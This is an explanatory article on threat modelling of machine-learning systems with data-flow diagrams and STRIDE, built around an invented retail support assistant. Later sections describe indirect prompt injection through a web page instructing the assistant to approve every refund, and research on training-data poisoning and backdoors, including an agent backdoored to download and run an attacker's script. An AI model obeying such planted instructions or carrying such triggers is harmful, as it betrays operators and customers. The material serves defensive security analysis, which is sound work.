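# Threat modelling of machine-learning systems with data-flow diagrams: where the threats fall

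## Data-flow diagrams, STRIDE and an example system

Threat modelling is the review of a system's design for security flaws, ideally before it is built. The analyst makes a simplified model of the system, works out what an attacker could do to each part, and decides what to do about it. In one widely used form, the model is a data-flow diagram, which shows the system as external entities, processes, data stores and the data flows between them. The analyst checks the diagram for six classes of threat whose initials spell STRIDE: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

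Engineers developed the method for ordinary software such as operating systems and databases. Machine-learning systems also have databases and servers, which are open to all the usual attacks, but they contain a model as well, whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. An attacker who can influence the data, or query the model enough times, may get what he wants without breaking into anything. An analyst applying the method to such a system therefore needs to know at which elements of the diagram these newer threats mostly occur.

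### Where the two tools came from

Data-flow diagrams are older than STRIDE. They come from structured analysis, a family of methods for specifying software that spread in the 1970s, and originally had no particular connection with security. Security analysts later added a symbol for changes in the level of trust. In *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling*, Liebl, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) attribute the diagrams' popularity to how quickly people grasp them and to a notation that works for both an outline and a detailed view.

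*The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) introduced STRIDE's six threat classes to Microsoft's product teams on 1 April 1999. It appeared in an internal company journal and was not public for more than a decade, according to Shostack's *20 Years of STRIDE*. The article does not mention data-flow diagrams and sorts threats by kind of product instead. For instance, Kohnfelder and Garg considered every server product open to elevation of privilege, but not desktop applications, because those left the operating system to handle privileged users.

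Microsoft's engineers combined the two tools over the following years. In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, Adam Shostack, who then ran the company's threat-modelling process, explains that Microsoft chose data-flow diagrams because they are easy to understand and because they follow the data, as many attacks on software do. In early sessions, a team would ask what the spoofing threat was for each element of the diagram, then the tampering threat, and so on, whether or not the question made sense for that element. Microsoft's 2007 blog post *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling* describes how this practice ended with the realisation that some classes of threat arise only at certain types of element.

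### The elements of the diagram

An external entity is a person, organisation or service that exchanges data with the system but is outside the system owner's control. A process is running code that transforms data, such as a training job or a web server. A data store is a place where data is kept, such as a file, database or log. A data flow is data moving from one element of the diagram to another. By convention, entities are drawn as rectangles, processes as circles, stores as pairs of parallel lines and flows as one-way arrows. A request and its response are therefore two separate flows.

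A dotted line marks a trust boundary, where the level of trust in data or code changes. Authors differ on where to draw one. Shostack draws it where the two sides run at different privilege levels. Christl and Tarrach (2021) also allow boundaries based on physical or legal separation in *The analysis approach of ThreatGet*, which describes a tool for automated threat analysis. In *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 Microsoft article, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues call boundaries perhaps the most subjective of the symbols, because people trust one another for some purposes and not for others.

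The same article shows how much depends on the drawing. Its worked example is an invented firm that collects accounting files from its sales staff, analyses them on a server and produces weekly reports. In the first draft of the diagram, data goes into the analysis database and nobody ever takes it out. The readers of the reports are missing, and with them every threat to the data on its way to those readers. Hernan and colleagues offer some rules of thumb against such mistakes:

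- Every data store needs someone who writes to it and someone who reads from it.
- Data does not pass straight from a person's head to a disk, so there must be a process in between.
- Similar elements inside one trust boundary can become a single element, if they use the same technology.
- Detail on both sides of a trust boundary in one drawing is a temptation to resist.

Following the last of these, their second draft replaces all the software on the salespeople's laptops with external entities. An attacker does not have to use the firm's own client program, so the analyst gains little by modelling it from the server's side.

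### The six threat classes

*STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007) pairs each class of threat with the security property it violates. Spoofing violates authentication, as when an attacker pretends to be another person, a web site or a program library. Tampering violates integrity by modifying data or code, whether on a disk or on a network. Repudiation violates non-repudiation, because someone denies having done something and nobody can prove otherwise. Information disclosure violates confidentiality by exposing information to someone with no right to see it. Denial of service violates availability, for example by crashing a server. Shostack also counts a packet that takes the attacker no effort to send but uses seconds of the victim's processor time. Elevation of privilege violates authorisation, as when a remote user gains the ability to run commands on a server.

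Repudiation differs somewhat from the other STRIDE categories. The University of Wisconsin course text *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025) points out that it is a separate act that lets the attacker escape blame, not a step in attacking a system. The vulnerabilities behind it are mostly missing records. Kohnfelder and Garg give as examples a system that does not audit failed logins and a mail system without signatures.

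The classes also overlap. An attacker who poses as an administrator gains an administrator's powers, so one act is both spoofing and elevation of privilege. Hernan and colleagues discuss an attacker who deletes a salesperson's machine from the list of approved machines. They call this tampering, but concede that denial of service would also fit and advise readers not to worry about the label. Gaps in the scheme are more serious than overlaps. The Wisconsin text describes a medical device that injures a patient after a configuration error, and notes that no STRIDE class covers the injury. Wrong output from a model raises a similar difficulty. If a chatbot invents a refund policy with no attacker involved, none of the six classes describes the harm.

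### The steps of an analysis

An analysis has four steps: draw the diagram, go through it to list threats (threat elicitation), rank them, and mitigate those that matter. The six classes are usually too abstract to elicit threats on their own, so Microsoft's engineers supplemented them with threat trees, which break a goal such as "tamper with a data flow" into concrete ways of achieving it. In an example from Hernan and colleagues, the analyst uses a tree to check whether the messages in a flow carry time stamps or counters. If they carry neither, a salesperson might be able to send the same valid sales file twice and win a bonus trip on the doubled figures. An earlier pass through the diagram had missed this threat. The example leaves open whether something in the accounting system already prevents it, and the team's next task is to find out.

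Practice varies most in the ranking step. Shostack's account of the Microsoft process has diagramming, enumeration, mitigation and verification, but no ranking. He criticises DREAD, which scores each threat for its damage, ease of exploitation and similar qualities, because it adds numbers without defining their scales and so makes a judgement look like a calculation. Jaal and Bahsi, in *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, include risk assessment among the stages of a complete threat model, but their own study of a healthcare system stops after identifying the threats. Hernan and colleagues rank informally, by exposure. They argue that a flow that crosses the internet deserves more of the team's time than one between two programs on the same server, but that the second still deserves some because the assumption that they share a server may be wrong.

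Shostack lists four ways to mitigate a threat, in order of preference: redesigning the system to eliminate it, applying a standard protection such as an access-control list, devising a new protection (with caution), and accepting the risk in line with the organisation's policy.

### STRIDE-per-element

STRIDE-per-element is a table of the classes to consider for each element type. It spares the analyst from asking all six questions everywhere.

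| Element type | S | T | R | I | D | E | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | X | | X | | | | An attacker can pose as the outside party, and the party can deny what it did. What happens inside it is beyond the owner's control. |
| Process | X | X | X | X | X | X | Running code has an identity, holds data in memory, uses resources, takes actions and has privileges. Each of these is open to abuse. |
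| Data flow | | X | | X | X | | Someone on the route can alter, read or block data in motion. A flow takes no actions and has no privileges. |
| Data store | | X | logs only | X | X | | Someone with access can change, read, delete or overfill data at rest. A store runs at no privilege level. A log is also the evidence against anyone who denies an action. |

The process row is the least intuitive, because people tend to associate disclosure with files and network traffic. Hernan and colleagues note that an attacker who can read a program's memory may not need to break into the database behind it. In their accounting system, a false collection process would receive all the sales data that the staff meant for the real one. An attacker who got the real process to run his code could then spoof, tamper or deny service at will.

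Two entries, repudiation at data stores and spoofing of data flows, are open to dispute. Microsoft's blog post lists repudiation for stores in general, but both of its explanations concern logs: an attacker may flood a log to hide what he did, and logs are nearly always the defence against repudiation. Hernan and colleagues do not list repudiation for stores. In *Threat Trees*, an appendix to his textbook on threat modelling, Shostack (2014) lists it only for stores that hold logs, and the table above follows him. He includes a tree for spoofing of a data flow because some people naturally think of spoofing that way, but he warns that it departs from the usual teaching and that its threats largely repeat those of spoofing a client or tampering with the flow.

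The table summarises experience and is not derived from theory. Shostack traces it to an unpublished analysis, by Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard, of entries in the public CVE list of vulnerabilities and cases from Microsoft's own security response centre. He does not claim that it applies universally. It covers the kinds of problem for which Microsoft issued updates, and he expects other organisations to extend or replace it. For example, the table has no cell for "information disclosure by external entity", which he suggests would be a fair description of some privacy problems. Applying the table to systems built around a trained model requires even more caution, because flaws in packaged software from the early 2000s are not obvious evidence about how such systems fail.

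In a variant, STRIDE-per-interaction, the analyst considers threats for each exchange between two elements instead of for each element. In *Threat Modeling and Security Analysis of Containers*, Wong, Chekole and colleagues (2021) describe it as an analysis of pairs of components. Jaal and Bahsi describe a narrower version, in which the analyst examines only the flows that cross a boundary. They think this suits large systems and prefer STRIDE-per-element for small and medium ones, where it gives broader coverage.

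### Threats to machine-learning systems

Teams build and run a machine-learning model in a cycle. They collect data, clean and label it, and train the model on it. They then deploy the model, which computes an answer for each new input, a step called inference. They monitor the deployed model's performance and often use what they learn in the next round of training. Jaal and Bahsi give monitoring a process of its own, because a model's accuracy can fall when incoming data drifts from the data it learned from. They leave out the design work that precedes data collection, which they say consists of expert decisions rather than well-defined data flows.

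A conventional threat is one that any software system would face, such as eavesdropping or file theft. An ML-specific threat works through what a model has learned or computes, so it can succeed even when access control and encryption work as intended. Jaal and Bahsi, who call the second kind adversarial, give the example of stealing a model. An attacker can use the conventional method of exploiting a flaw in a network service to copy the model file, or can query the model repeatedly and reconstruct it from the answers. In practice the two kinds combine, since the attacker may first need a conventional intrusion to get around a limit on the number of queries.

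The names of the ML-specific attacks have varied from author to author. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, set out to give the field a common language. These are the main classes in plain words:

- **Poisoning** means placing data in a training set or retrieval source so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025), in *ThreMoLIA*, define it for training data only, but a system that looks up documents while it runs gives the attacker a second place to put such material.
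- **Evasion** means altering an input at inference time so that the model gives a wrong result. A spammer who respells a few words until the filter lets the message through is evading the filter.
- **Prompt injection** is text that a language model obeys as an instruction against its operator's intent. It is direct if the user types it, and indirect if it arrives in documents, mail or the results of a tool.
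- **Model extraction** means reproducing a model's behaviour or parameters from its answers to queries.
- **Membership inference** means finding out from a model's answers whether a given record was in its training data. If all the records in the training data are complaints, a yes reveals that the person complained.

Poisoning that targets training data happens early in the cycle, but its effect appears only at inference. The other four attacks take place while the system is running.

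### An example: the support assistant

The following example is invented. A retailer runs a support assistant, a chat service that answers customers' questions about products and orders. The assistant uses a general language model from an outside supplier, which the retailer fine-tuned (trained further) on its own examples. It also uses retrieval, meaning that before the model answers, software looks up relevant passages from public web pages, such as manufacturers' manuals and couriers' delivery notices, and adds them to the prompt.

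Four external entities exchange data with the assistant: the customer, the public web sites, a labelling contractor who marks up example conversations, and the supplier of the base model.

The retailer runs five processes. Data preparation turns raw conversations and the contractor's labels into training examples. Fine-tuning trains the base model on these examples to produce a new version. Document indexing fetches web pages, cuts them into passages and encodes each passage as a list of numbers. The orchestrator is the code that assembles prompts for the language model, fetches documents and carries out tool calls, which are the model's requests for an action (here, looking up or changing something in a customer's account). Inference is the server that runs the model.

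The system has five data stores. The training set holds the prepared examples. The model registry holds trained model files, their versions and their metadata. The vector index holds the encoded passages. The conversation log keeps what customers and the assistant wrote, and the customer records hold orders, addresses and payments. The model appears in the diagram twice, as a file in the registry and as running code at inference, although other analysts have drawn models differently.

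Seventeen data flows connect these elements.

| | From | To | What moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Labelling contractor | Data preparation | Labelled conversations |
| 2 | Conversation log | Data preparation | Past conversations |
| 3 | Data preparation | Training set | Training examples |
| 4 | Training set | Fine-tuning | Training examples |
| 5 | Base-model supplier | Fine-tuning | The base model |
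| 6 | Fine-tuning | Model registry | A new model version |
| 7 | Model registry | Inference | The version in use |
| 8 | Public web sites | Document indexing | Web pages |
| 9 | Document indexing | Vector index | Encoded passages |
| 10 | Vector index | Orchestrator | Passages that match a question |
| 11 | Customer | Orchestrator | Questions |
| 12 | Orchestrator | Inference | The assembled prompt |
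| 13 | Inference | Orchestrator | An answer or a tool call |
| 14 | Orchestrator | Customer | The answer |
| 15 | Orchestrator | Customer records | Lookups and changes |
| 16 | Customer records | Orchestrator | Account data |
| 17 | Orchestrator | Conversation log | The exchange |

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken (11). The orchestrator encodes the question in the same numerical form as the passages and retrieves the nearest ones from the index (10), perhaps a page from the manufacturer on returns. It sends the question and the passages to inference in a prompt (12). The model replies with a tool call for the customer's latest order (13). The orchestrator looks the order up (15, 16), sends the result to the model in a second prompt, receives an answer and passes it on (14). Then it writes the exchange to the log (17). Some weeks later that conversation may be among the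 examples for the next round of fine-tuning (2, 3, 4), so a customer's message can affect the model that answers other customers.

The diagram satisfies the rules of thumb from Hernan and colleagues. Each of the five data stores has a writer and a reader, and every flow has a process on at least one end. Unlike Jaal and Bahsi's healthcare diagram, it has no separate monitoring process, so the retailer would have to monitor the system using the conversation log.

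### The table applied to the assistant

The assistant has 31 elements, which makes it a small system by Microsoft's standards, since Shostack put the typical diagram at between 10 and 150. Applying the STRIDE-per-element table mechanically gives 105 cells, each pairing one element with one threat class.

| Element type | Elements | S | T | R | I | D | E | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
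| External entities | 4 | 4 | – | 4 | – | – | – | 8 |
| Processes | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| Data flows | 17 | – | 17 | – | 17 | 17 | – | 51 |
| Data stores | 5 | – | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | – | 16 |
| All | 31 | 9 | 27 | 10 | 27 | 27 | 5 | 105 |

Among the stores, only the conversation log has a repudiation cell. An analyst who followed Microsoft's blog post and gave repudiation to every store would have 109 cells. STRIDE-per-interaction gives a shorter list. The seventeen flows connect fourteen pairs of elements. If the retailer drew one trust boundary around everything it runs, only flows 1, 5, 8, 11 and 14 would cross it.

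A cell marks a possible threat for the analyst to assess, and the analyst may well conclude that it is not worth worrying about. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element*, a companion to the earlier post, finds at least 18 threats in a diagram of a single small component but adds that many or most of them do not mean much. If the component is a programming interface that treats all callers alike, it hardly matters that one caller could pose as another. On this account, the real work is analysing each threat after the table has been used to identify it.

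Data flows have almost half of the cells because there are seventeen of them, at three cells each. This does not show that they are where a machine-learning system is most at risk, since the number of flows depends on how finely the analyst draws the diagram. Merging the orchestrator and inference into one process would remove a process and two flows, and the total would fall to 93. Drawing the search query that the orchestrator sends to the vector index, which the diagram leaves out, would add three cells. The number of cells per element does not measure risk either, because the table fixed it at six for a process and three for a flow before anyone applied it to a model.

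A cell also does not distinguish conventional threats from ML-specific ones. For example, an attacker on the network could tamper with the flow from the public web sites to document indexing (8) by altering a page on its way to the retailer. An encrypted connection would prevent this. But the owner of the web site could also write into the page a sentence telling the assistant to approve every refund. Encryption would not stop that instruction from reaching the model, because the page arrives exactly as its owner sent it. The total would be 105 whether an analyst listed this second threat under tampering with the flow, listed it at the web site, the index or the orchestrator, or missed it altogether.

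## Whether a model is a process, a data store or an external entity

An analyst must classify a model as one of the element types before applying the STRIDE-per-element table, because the table assigns threats by type. A process gets all six threat classes, an external entity gets only spoofing and repudiation, and a data store without logs gets only tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. The lists for the external entity and the data store do not overlap, so two analysts using the table could find entirely different threats in the same model if they classified it differently.

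Jaal and Bahsi reviewed earlier published diagrams before drawing their own and concluded that there was no common practice on whether to show a model as a process, a data store or an external entity.

### The published choices

According to Jaal and Bahsi, *Threat Modeling for Mobile Health Systems* (Cagnazzo, Hertlein and colleagues, 2018) shows the whole AI component as one external entity. This is the simplest way to draw it, but Jaal and Bahsi say it keeps the analyst from finding important threats such as tampering and information disclosure. Jaal's earlier master's thesis, *Threat Modelling for AI/ML-Based Healthcare Systems* (2024), adds that questions about trust boundaries remain even if the component comes from a third party.

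Jaal and Bahsi make the same criticism of *Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Alatwi and Morisset, 2022), which analyses a system that looks for attacks in network traffic. They report that its diagram shows data preparation and model training as processes but the deployed model as an entity. They may have misread the diagram. Alatwi's doctoral thesis, *Evaluation and Detection of Adversarial Attacks in ML-based NIDS* (2024), models threats to the same kind of system and classes the machine-learning components as processes, because they take in data and produce output. Jaal's thesis also faults the 2022 diagram for having no end user or other entities. Unless Alatwi changed the diagram between the paper and the thesis, Cagnazzo and colleagues' diagram is the only clear case of a model drawn as an entity.

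*A Threat Analysis Methodology for Security Requirements Elicitation* (Wilhjelm and Younis, 2020) considers a model obtained from a third party. According to Jaal and Bahsi, it shows the application software and the repository that holds the model as one process, which they think may be too coarse to reveal specific threats.

Jaal and Bahsi put the deployed model in a model registry and drew the registry as a data store. They rejected an external entity because it represents an outside party and gets only two threat classes. They rejected a process because a registry does not usually start connections. They compared the registry to a database because it responds to queries from other components and has no contact with end users.

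Nagaraja and Bahsi (2025), in *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, came to the opposite conclusion, although Bahsi co-wrote both papers and both appeared in the same year. Their system runs a ready-made language model on its own servers. They drew the model as a process because it actively handles users' input, they control it, and it fits with the rest of the architecture. They also wanted to consider spoofing and elevation of privilege, which are not assigned to data stores. They started from openCHA, an open-source framework for health chatbots that reaches its language model through an outside provider's programming interface (API). They say that if they had kept that arrangement, they would have drawn the model as an external entity, with spoofing and repudiation as the main threats.

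### What each choice leaves out

Suppose the retailer in the invented support-assistant example drew its registry and inference server together as one external entity. The flows to and from the entity would still have cells for tampering and disclosure, so the analyst might notice that an attacker could alter a prompt or read an answer in transit. But no cell would lead the analyst to ask whether somebody could replace or copy the stored model file.

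Drawing the model as a single process covers all six threat classes but loses detail. "Tampering with the model" could mean replacing a file in the registry or altering a running program, and an analyst may consider the cell finished after thinking of only one. The two attacks need different access, and different measures prevent them.

Treating the model as a data store is the hardest choice to assess, because Jaal and Bahsi argue for it in the most detail. In their diagram, the central healthcare system sends patient data to the registry and receives a prediction in a separate flow. But a data store only keeps data. Some running code must turn the patient's readings into a prediction, and the diagram has no symbol for that code. Jaal acknowledges this difficulty in the thesis, writing that the registry differs from a generic data store because it holds the model that makes the predictions,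 but maintains that the threats to a store still apply "in some ways".

When inference is modelled as part of a data store, analysts have no prompt to consider the server. An attacker might set up a false inference server to collect patients' data (spoofing), or send a crafted request that exploits a flaw in the serving software and runs commands on the machine (elevation of privilege). These conventional threats to a running server are the clearest omissions. By analysing the data flows, Jaal and Bahsi still found several ML-specific threats that they would have missed by considering the store alone, including evasion, as tampering with the query flow, and membership inference at the prediction flow.

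Their analogy with a database is partly sound. Analysts routinely draw databases as stores, even though a database engine is a running program that computes answers to queries. This simplification is reasonable if the engine is a standard product and the answers consist of records that somebody put there, but a prediction is not such a record. The other reason, that a registry answers queries without starting connections, does not distinguish a store from a process. Jaal and Bahsi give authentication servers as an example of a process, and these also mainly answer requests.

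They could also defend the drawing as easier to use. They prefer STRIDE to more complex methods because people with different backgrounds do threat modelling together and need to reach a common understanding. They make this argument for the method as a whole, not for the registry, but it would also support using fewer symbols so that a doctor or a manager could follow the diagram more easily.

Four experts reviewed the diagram, and all of them accepted the registry as a data store. This is weak support, because the experts came from the authors' professional networks and were judging whether the choice was valid, not whether another would be better. One of them, a postdoctoral researcher in privacy-preserving machine learning for healthcare, suggested splitting the registry into two elements, one for the deployed model and one for older models and metadata. Jaal's thesis lists this among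 possible improvements, but the later paper keeps a single registry. The split would not solve the problem by itself, since both new elements could still be data stores, but it would separate the model that answers queries from the ones that are only kept in storage.

Nagaraja and Bahsi treat the language model as a process, which seems right for a model that the owner runs, but their spoofing examples could support this choice better. In one, an attacker delivers a fake model update. In the other, an attacker impersonates the Task Planner, the component that sends prompts to the model. The attacker doesn't pose as the language model in either example. Their diagram has separate elements for the Task Planner and the repository that supplies updates, and spoofing already applies to both types of element. A better example would have been a false language model that receives patients' questions.

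### One model in three places

These disagreements largely disappear if the analyst stops looking for a single symbol. The argument has five premises:

1. An element's type depends on its part in the system. Either data rests there, or code transforms data there, or an outside party acts there.
2. A trained model at rest is a file of weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. It does nothing until a program loads it, so it belongs in a data store.
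3. Inference is running code that combines the weights with an input and computes an answer. It is a process.
4. A supplier who delivers a model, or answers queries with one, is outside the system owner's control. The supplier is an external entity.
5. The notation does not limit anything to one appearance. A payroll program is a file on a disk and also, once somebody starts it, a process.

"The model" may therefore be an external entity, a data store and a process. In the retailer's diagram, the base model comes from the supplier, which is an external entity. The registry, a data store, holds a fine-tuned version, and the inference process runs it.

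The first premise is the most open to dispute. Both papers co-written by Bahsi choose the element type partly for the threats it brings. Jaal and Bahsi reject an external entity because it gets too few threat classes, and Nagaraja and Bahsi want a process because it gets spoofing and elevation of privilege. This is a sensible check on a finished diagram, because a diagram that rules out a threat known to be real must be wrong somewhere. But it is circular as the main criterion, because an analyst who already knows which threat classes apply to the model does not need the table.

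The fourth premise also differs in kind from the two before it, because "store" and "process" describe what an element does, whereas "entity" describes who controls it. A supplier's inference server runs code just as the retailer's own does. The analyst draws it as an entity because the retailer cannot repair it, and its list of threats is short because the retailer is not responsible for the rest. Nagaraja and Bahsi explicitly apply this idea to the outside repository that supplies their model. They leave tampering, disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege at the repository to the provider's service-level agreement, but keep the flow from the repository to their own system in the analysis.

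Their diagram already has the three-part split. The repository is an entity, the language model is a process, and the model versions are in a data store, with a further process that fetches and deploys them. Shostack (2026), in *PHANTOM-B*, draws a similar diagram, with separate labels for Hugging Face (a public repository of models), training, the model weights, and Llama, which runs the weights. Shostack says that data-flow diagrams need no extension to accommodate language models, but he adds a second list of threats, specific to language models, which he applies both to models that an organisation runs and to those a provider offers. With such a list, a wrong element type does less harm, because the analyst considers prompt injection whatever symbol the model has.

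Splitting the model into separate elements helps most when an attacker can reach the same goal in two ways, as with stealing a model. Access control on the registry would stop an attacker from copying the file but have no effect on model extraction through queries. The split gives the analyst a reason to look for both routes.

### The cost in diagram size

The split makes the diagram larger. The next table compares five ways of drawing the invented assistant. The supplier is a separate entity in all five, which differ only in how they treat the registry, inference and, in one case, the orchestrator.

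| How the retailer draws its own model | Classes for the model | Elements in the diagram | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| One external entity | S, R | 29 | 95 |
| One data store | T, I, D | 29 | 96 |
| One process | All six | 29 | 99 |
| One process that also includes the orchestrator | All six | 26 | 87 |
| A store and a process, with a flow between them | T, I, D for the store; all six for the process | 31 | 105 |

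Compared with a single store, the split adds two elements and nine cells, six for inference and three for the flow that loads the model (7). Drawing an entity instead of a store changes the total by only one cell but replaces every question about the model.

The increase would be modest in the published diagrams too. Jaal and Bahsi's diagram has 39 elements: two entities, ten processes, two stores and 25 flows. Adding an inference process and a flow to load the model would bring this to 41, because the existing query and prediction flows could connect to the new process. Nagaraja and Bahsi's diagram, which has the split, contains 49 elements.

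An analyst can divide elements almost indefinitely, so they need a rule for when to stop. Jaal and Bahsi separate training from tuning because different teams may carry them out on different infrastructure. They keep data engineering as one process, although they say it could be several, with a database for the raw data. Nagaraja and Bahsi merge four of openCHA's components into two for simplicity. A reasonable criterion is to separate two things if different people can reach them or if different measures protect them. The retailer's registry and inference server meet both conditions. Customers' text reaches the inference server in every prompt but never reaches the registry, and signing a model file doesn't limit queries. Whether to split the registry again, as the expert proposed, depends on whether the people who can change the deployed version differ from those who can change the archive.

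The same judgement applies to flows. *Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, includes a sketch of threats to a model that omits the model's responses, because the reader can take them for granted. A companion sketch of threats from a model includes the response because it is the threat, a phishing email. A third sketch shows racist material from Twitter reaching Microsoft's chatbot Tay. The post says this sketch is probably wrong about how the material got there, since Microsoft did not retrain a full model after every message, but it still shows that no process checked the quality of the data. Some simplifications are therefore harmless, but leaving out inference is more serious by the standard of Amazon Web Services, whose guidance on generative AI calls for diagrams that follow the data from request to response. A diagram that folds inference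 into the registry doesn't show where the response comes from.

### Harder cases

An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained on top of a base model without changing it. The inference server loads both. The adapter is data at rest, and the registry can hold it alongside the base model if the same people can write to both. If only administrators could change the retailer's base models but every data scientist could upload an adapter, two stores would be better, because somebody who replaced the adapter could change the assistant's answers while a check on the base model's file still succeeded.

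A hosted API that the customer fine-tunes is harder to classify because control is divided. The supplier keeps the weights and runs the servers, while the retailer sends training examples and decides which version to use. Nagaraja and Bahsi's rule makes the supplier an external entity, but the retailer still needs its own data store for the examples and a flow that carries them to the supplier, and poisoning can be recorded there. The fine-tuned model might also reveal the retailer's examples in its answers to someone else, but the table has no cell for disclosure by an entity, a gap that Shostack has noted in connection with privacy. The retailer could instead draw the fine-tuned model as a process behind a trust boundary and consider all six classes of threat. It could not fix most of the problems it found, but it could ask the supplier about them or decide not to send certain data.

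For a model on the user's own device, the right drawing depends on what the owner wants to protect. If the retailer shipped a small model inside its phone app, its servers could not verify whether a result came from that model or from a program the user had written, so the phone would be an external entity to the servers. Hernan and colleagues treated the salespeople's laptops the same way in their accounting example. But if the retailer wanted to keep the weights secret, that drawing would omit the main threat, which is that the user copies the file. The diagram would then need to show the weights as a data store on the device and inference as a process, even though the user controls both.

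The context window is the text a language model can use when it produces an answer: the operator's instructions, the user's question, retrieved passages and earlier messages. In the assistant, the orchestrator assembles this text afresh for each call. The text travels to inference in a flow (12) and stays in the server's working memory while the model computes. The window therefore needs no symbol of its own, although it contains data as a store does. If the server keeps processed prompts for later calls, that cache is a store. A more detailed diagram could use separate flows to show where instructions and customers' messages came from, but it would not separate trusted instructions from untrusted text inside the window, because the flows would still meet at inference. Shostack attributes prompt injection to the model's compression of system prompts, user prompts and everything else into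 the same statistical tokens.

Long-term memory, by contrast, is a data store. An agent (a language model that carries out tasks over many steps) may save notes and read them in a later session. Nagaraja and Bahsi's diagram has a similar store, the Data Pipeline, which keeps prompts and intermediate results for the components that plan and execute tasks. Among its threats they list an attacker inserting false metadata that leads the system to a wrong diagnosis. The support assistant has no such memory. Adding one would require a store and two flows, one to the orchestrator and one from it, which makes nine more cells. The analyst would also have to consider that text from one conversation could enter the prompt in another. If the retailer instead fine-tuned the model on past conversations, the memory would be in the weights, which are stored in the registry.

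## Data stores: training sets, model files, retrieval indexes and logs

Tampering deserves the most attention among the threats to a machine-learning system's data stores, because the model learns from some stores and reads from others.

Tampering with a training set is harder to undo than tampering with ordinary records. In the invented support-assistant scenario, if an attacker changes a delivery address in the retailer's customer records, one parcel goes astray, the customer complains, and staff correct the row. If the attacker instead gets a false example into the training set, nothing happens until the next round of fine-tuning. The example then slightly changes many of the model's weights and may affect answers to customers who have no connection with it. Deleting the example afterwards does not restore the weights. The retailer would have to work out which examples were false, then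 return to an older model or train a new one.

The attacker may also need less access. He normally has to break into a database to change an address, but he can get an example into a training set by contributing it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, notes that organisations typically collect instruction data from crowd workers or open-source communities and find this data hard to vet. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), guidance written for Microsoft's security reviews, tells analysts to assume that an attacker has compromised both the training data and its provider. Its review questions include whether the team could trace a bad entry to where it entered the dataset, and whether the team could go back to an earlier version of the model.

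### Targeted, indiscriminate and backdoor poisoning

In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to get particular inputs wrong. Marshall and colleagues give the example of an attacker who submits an antivirus program as malware, so that a classifier learns to flag it and customers' machines stop using it. Indiscriminate poisoning makes the model worse overall. Their example is a company that trains on oil-futures data from a reputable website after an attacker has broken into the site.

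A backdoor is a form of targeted poisoning in which the model behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists single tokens, sentences and writing styles among the triggers that researchers have used in text. Ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the trigger, so a backdoored model can pass them.

The amount of poison matters differently for indiscriminate attacks and backdoors. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied the indiscriminate kind by training pairs of language models, one on clean text and one on text of which a share ε was corrupt. They compared the two models' perplexity on clean text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of one). The relative increase Δ roughly followed a power law:

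Δ ≈ C εᵃ

The exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time. Smooth theory predicts a = 2, because a trained model is at a minimum of its loss function, poison moves it a distance proportional to ε, and the loss near the minimum rises with the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues argue that the discrepancy arises because some of what a model has to learn occurs only in rare, extreme examples, and a training procedure that gives those examples more influence also gives poison more influence.

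Halder and colleagues use a simplified linear model in which damage grows as a power of the amount of poison. The exponent is q/(q+2) when the ratio of parameters to examples is fixed, and 2 − 2/q when examples are plentiful, where a higher q means fewer extreme values. With q = 3, removing nine tenths of the poison would reduce the damage by a factor of about 4 in the first case and 22 in the second, compared with 100 in the smooth theory. They present the link to real language models as a hypothesis. If it holds, an imperfect filter helps less than the smooth theory predicts.

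### How many documents a backdoor needs

Carlini and colleagues argued in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023) that an outsider could alter the web data that models train on, for example by editing Wikipedia or buying expired domains that datasets still referred to. In later experiments, researchers assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, even that share is a great deal of text, so the attack seemed less practical as models grew.

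Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with about 20 tokens per parameter in the main runs. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They trained three models for each of 24 configurations, 72 in total.

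One hundred poisoned documents did not work, but 250 did at every model size. Souly and colleagues counted a perplexity increase above 50 as a success, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the number of documents mattered much more than their share. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

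Their results are limited because gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach and they did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, a trigger made the model switch from English to German, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened this effect.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested both points. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then turned each into an agent that runs commands on a computer. This second phase had three stages, all using clean data: example conversations, human preferences, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. The trigger was either a rare string, which the attacker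 would have to plant where the agent reads it, or any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a victim's machine.

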